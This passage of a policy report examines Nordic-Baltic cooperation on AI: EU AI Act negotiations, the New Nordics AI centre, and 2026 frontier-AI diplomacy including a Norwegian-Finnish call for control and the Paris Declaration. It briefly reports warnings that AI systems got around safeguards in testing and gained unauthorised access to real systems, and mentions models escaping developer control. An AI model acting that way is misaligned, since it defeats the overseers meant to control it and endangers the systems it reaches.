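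The Czech Republic, which had signed the non-paper, held the presidency when the EU Council added the exemption. Of the seven countries that held the presidency between the law's proposal and its adoption, only Slovenia had not signed. The others were Portugal, France, the Czech Republic, Sweden, Spain and Belgium. The coalition was therefore well placed to influence the text, but Sweden was its only Nordic-Baltic member to hold the presidency in that period.

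The non-paper passes the timing test and partly passes the content test, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of regional influence. Five of the region's governments signed it, but there is no known evidence that they first agreed on it among themselves. The other nine signatories also had enough population to block a law without those five. Denmark may have made a real difference by bringing the 14 together, but that would show Danish rather than regional influence.

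### The Swedish and Danish presidencies

Sweden held the EU Council presidency in the first half of 2023, after ministers had agreed its negotiating mandate under the Czech presidency. Parliament did not settle its own position until 14 June, and the trilogues began the same day. Sweden then had just over two weeks to negotiate within that mandate on behalf of all 27 governments. Spain led the EU Council's side from July until the political deal in December.

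Holding the presidency also doesn't necessarily make a country more central in the EU Council. Johansson and colleagues found that representatives did not name a state as a partner more often when it held the presidency. The AI Act did not depend on the region's votes at the end either, because the ambassadors of all 27 member states backed the final text in February 2024.

Denmark chaired the EU Council in the second half of 2025, when the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. The proposal was one of two parts of the Digital Omnibus of 19 November; the other covered data and other digital rules. The AI part would postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. Denmark had six weeks to start the EU Council's work before Cyprus took over. Ireland followed in July 2026, and the EU Council settled its position on the data part while Ireland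 was chair.

The ministers met in Tampere 13 days before the Commission's announcement, with the identity wallet on their agenda. NoBaReg met in Copenhagen five days after the announcement and heard a presentation on the package, mostly about the data laws within its mandate. The presenter expected the changes to the Data Act to have no immediate consequences for Danish law, and noted that other governments would have to analyse their own laws. The minutes record no common position on either part of the package.

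## Is the cooperation mostly declarations, and does it address frontier AI risk?

The cooperation has gone beyond declarations by producing a regional AI centre and several joint projects, but these mainly help organisations in the region adopt AI and comply with EU law. Neither the recommendations from a regional AI forum in 2024 nor the Nordic-Baltic leaders' statement of June 2026 dealt with the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president took up that subject in September 2026, in a call they launched themselves rather than through a Nordic-Baltic body. Norway has since promised to bring the subject into the regional cooperation in 2027.

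### From an expert group to an AI centre

The centre's backers seem to have expected criticism that the region mostly issues declarations. Nordic Innovation's launch announcement, *New Nordic-Baltic AI Center launched*, calls the centre "a concrete step from vision to action".

In 2023, five years after the ministers had promised ethical guidelines, Nordic Innovation, the Nordic Council of Ministers' innovation agency, brought together 23 specialists as the Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group. The group recommended a "Nordic Centre for Responsible AI" to help businesses develop and adopt AI responsibly, according to the agency's *Laying the Foundation for a Nordic and Baltic AI Center*.

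The next stage was a forum in Copenhagen on 30 August 2024, with more than 100 leaders from government, business, universities and other institutions. Its organisers, who included the Danish industry group DI Digital, published 21 proposals in *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness, 2024). They took sole responsibility for the proposals, which therefore do not commit any government. By then the planned centre was called the "Nordic Center for Applied AI", and its tasks included attracting investment and increasing the use of AI. The digital ministers discussed AI cooperation in Stockholm that November, according to Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development.

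The centre opened as New Nordics AI in October 2025. National AI organisations from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden founded it, and the Nordic Council of Ministers gave it DKK 30 million (about €4 million) for its first three years (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2025, *New centre for artificial intelligence launched to promote use of AI*). That is about €0.12 per inhabitant of the eight countries over three years. The grant can cover a secretariat and some projects, but not training large models or much testing of them.

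Responsible use remained part of the centre's mission, but the title of its own press release, New Nordics AI's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region*, shows where the emphasis lay. Its early projects fit that description:

- The AI Act Implementation Network gives companies tools and guidance for complying with the law. It is mainly useful to start-ups and small firms without lawyers of their own, according to Nordic Innovation's *Establishing a Nordic AI Act Implementation Network*.
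- A network on language models, with money from the Nordic culture ministers, aims to protect the region's smaller languages, as Digital Watch reported in *Nordic ministers fund AI language model network*.
- The centre has mapped AI start-ups and sources of funding, and one of its founders, AI Sweden, is mapping uses of AI in health care, according to GRIP's *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action*.

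The Baltic states became partners on 6 November 2026. Latvia had already signed a three-year memorandum with the centre in October. Šimonytė reports that the memorandum covers implementing the AI Act, technology for regional languages, wider use of AI in business, and digital skills.

The table sets the seven commitments of 2018 against this later work.

| Commitment, May 2018 | Later work | What it amounts to |
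|---|---|---|
| Skills | Digital skills in the centre's memorandum with Latvia | Agreement to cooperate |
| Access to data | A Nordic-Baltic data hub, proposed after the 2024 forum | Proposal |
| Ethical guidelines and principles | The 23-member expert group | Advice, which led to the centre |
| Common standards | Joint certification of digital identity wallets | Practical project, but not on AI |
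| A prominent place for AI in the European discussion | Joint events in Brussels, proposed after the 2024 forum | Proposal |
| No unnecessary regulation | The AI Act Implementation Network | Help with complying, not a change in the rules |
| Collaboration through the Nordic Council of Ministers | New Nordics AI | Institution with a budget |

The criticism is therefore too harsh on the cooperation within the region. A company in Tallinn or Bergen may well benefit from shared guidance on the AI Act, and small language communities have good reason to pool their work. But the two commitments on policy outside the region have produced the least. The forum's organisers wanted regional priorities to be "reflected in EU AI legislation", but the EU had already adopted the AI Act when they wrote this. New Nordics AI has a mandate to support policy development, and its work with companies could give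 governments evidence about which rules cause problems. That evidence would be useful for lobbying, although none of the projects above is intended for that purpose.

The digital ministers' recent joint statements have also been on other subjects. In 2024 they called for a joint approach to subsea communication cables, in a statement published by the Nordic Council of Ministers. The *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation* (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2025), issued in Tampere, covers identity wallets and is an example of how a declaration can lead to practical work. Computer Weekly reported that the governments followed a joint declaration with a project on a shared certification system, which was due to start testing in April 2026. Unlike the 2018 commitments on AI, the project had a technical product to deliver and an EU timetable to meet.

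### Frontier AI in the regional texts

In 2018 the ministers mentioned "ethical and other risks" of AI without describing them. They did not address frontier AI, which is understandable because the general-purpose models that now worry governments did not yet exist.

Frontier AI risk was a well-established subject by the end of 2023. That November, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the UK, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. None of the eight Nordic-Baltic countries signed in its own name, although the six EU members took part through the EU. This is weak evidence that the eight neglected the risk, because the summit was small and the UK chose whom to invite.

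The proposals from the 2024 forum are better evidence, since the organisers chose the subjects themselves, nine months after the Bletchley summit. The proposals covered trust, cybersecurity and the environmental effects of AI, but not the possibility that a very capable model could help someone carry out a major attack or escape its developer's control. One of the 21 proposals did concern the most advanced models. The organisers wanted a European task force to resolve problems that might delay access to "state-of-the-art foundation models", because they feared that companies in the EU would fall behind.

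The prime ministers had a similar focus when they met in Tallinn on 9 June 2026. The Finnish government's preview, *Pääministeri Orpo Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden huippukokoukseen Tallinnaan* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026), lists AI together with competitiveness. In their joint statement, the Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers (2026) promised shared AI capabilities, cooperation on data and computing capacity, and "responsible and secure use of AI", including in crisis management. They also wanted to prepare for disruptions to digital infrastructure. These commitments address real security concerns about how the region's own institutions use AI and keep their systems running. The leaders did not mention testing frontier models or what to do if one caused serious harm.

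This is understandable, because the companies that develop the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, so Nordic and Baltic authorities have little direct control over them. The Commission also centrally supervises compliance with the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Regional cooperation can probably do more to help hospitals buy AI systems than to help frontier developers' safety teams.

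But the region's size doesn't fully explain the gap. The forum's organisers also asked the eight governments to push for coherent global AI rules in the EU, the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on advanced AI, so they evidently thought small countries could influence global governance. They argued that exporters need compatible rules, and they could have added an argument about safety. Faster adoption also makes the region more dependent on models that others build, which gives it a stronger interest in their safety.

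### The call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories warned that AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three demands:

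1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
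3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

This is much more specific than anything on AI risk in the 2018 declaration or the June 2026 statement. The third demand is the most cautious because the signatories asked governments only to "explore" an institution.

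The call had 22 signatories at launch: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The call remained open to other leaders.

Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia were on the launch list, but Sweden and Lithuania were not. The call was therefore not a common position of the eight Nordic-Baltic countries when it appeared. Sweden and Lithuania could still sign later, and their absence doesn't show that they opposed the demands.

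The region was still well represented. Four of its six EU members signed at launch, compared with four of the other 21 (Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain). Close contacts between neighbours may have helped Støre and Stubb find support quickly, but the Nordic-Baltic governments may also have been more receptive to the idea.

Stubb's office presented the call as the two leaders' own initiative in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026). In the announcement, Støre said that Norway and Finland were working closely with other countries and would promote the call during the UN's high-level week. Neither the announcement nor the call mentions NB8 or the Nordic Council of Ministers, and the statement from the NB8 leaders' meeting three months earlier included nothing similar. On this evidence, the call was Norwegian-Finnish diplomacy that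 most of the neighbours supported.

The absence of the largest AI powers weakens the call more than the absence of two neighbours. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the American and Chinese governments, the signatories could not regulate most frontier developers in their home countries. They could set conditions for selling models in their own markets, and von der Leyen's support could help with that in the EU, but the call created no obligations.

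On the day of the launch, an interviewer raised this objection with Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, asking him what a call changes. He conceded that it was a fair point, but said Norway had little choice except to use all the diplomatic, political and cooperative means it had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). He saw no other solution when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. His answer gives a small country a good reason to try diplomacy but doesn't show that the diplomacy works.

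### Did the call influence the Paris Declaration?

An early test came seven weeks later, on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. The Dutch foreign ministry published it the next day (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Of the eight Nordic-Baltic countries, only Norway and Finland signed.

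The signatories listed the call among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". The 2018 declaration lacks this kind of documentary credit. However, the call was one of five examples, alongside the Hiroshima process, companies' safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, a G7 meeting in Evian and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. Støre's and Stubb's countries were also signatories, so they were partly crediting themselves.

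| Demand in the call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Not in these words. Signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Independent evaluation with enough access | Partly. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common standards | Yes. A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk |
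| Shared reporting of serious incidents | Yes in principle, but the form of any new mechanism is open |
| Access to expertise in all regions | Partly. More accessible evaluation methods and a public repository of results |
| A possible international institution | No |

The declaration overlaps considerably with the call, but mostly on ideas that were already common in AI diplomacy. It omits the call's most distinctive demand, an institution that would convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The Paris signatories also went further than the call in some respects. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

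Five of the nine governments had signed the call at launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The call may have helped bring them to Paris. The other four were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and at least the UK had plans of its own. According to Stanciuc, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency. Some declaration therefore seems likely even without the call.

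The call probably added some momentum, and the governments behind it can point to a text that acknowledges it, but attributing any particular promise to them is much harder. Any credit belongs to Norway and Finland, since the other four Nordic-Baltic governments that had supported the call did not sign in Paris.

### Norway's plans for 2027

Norway had begun to link the call to the regional cooperation three days before the Paris signing. At the digital ministers' meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, Micaelsen announced that frontier AI safety would be Norway's main priority as chair in 2027. According to Nordic Defence Sector, Norway intends to follow up on the call, and its other priorities are digital security, digital sovereignty and a more integrated digital region.

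At the same meeting, the ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, meaning the region's ability to develop and control critical technology. They thought the region had become too reliant on a few providers, and they wanted closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity and protecting subsea cables. As Šimonytė summarises the statement, they also wanted to stay open to international partners and fair competition. Dependence on foreign providers is related to frontier AI risk because the same companies often supply both cloud services and advanced models. But buying cloud services from more companies would not by itself enable the region to tell whether a new model is dangerous.

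A high-level forum in Copenhagen that day also produced 14 recommendations. Šimonytė cites recommendations to make it easier for AI companies to work across borders, use more AI in health care, include AI in teacher education, and coordinate on EU rules for data centres. The older agenda of adoption and competitiveness thus continued alongside Norway's announcement.

Norway could most obviously start with the call's second demand, because it is addressed to regional organisations as well as governments. MR-DIGITAL could agree on how the eight countries report serious AI incidents to one another, or on which evaluations public bodies should ask for before they buy an advanced model. The officials' network NoBaReg could help only if its mandate were widened to include AI. A chair can put these subjects on the agenda but cannot make the other governments agree. Norway would have to persuade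 Sweden and Lithuania, which have not signed, as well as the countries that have.

Norway is also working on frontier AI risk outside the region and at home. On 12 November, Micaelsen and his British counterpart signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Under the statement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and AI Norway are to share best practices on testing and evaluation and exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. The statement is not binding and depends on available resources. The next day, Norway's digital ministry announced a fast-working expert group on what AI means for fundamental national security interests (*Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026).

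The British agreement makes sense because AISI already has experience testing frontier models, and it could help Norway's neighbours if Norway shares what it learns. But for now, Norway's most concrete arrangement on testing advanced AI is with a country outside the Nordic-Baltic cooperation.
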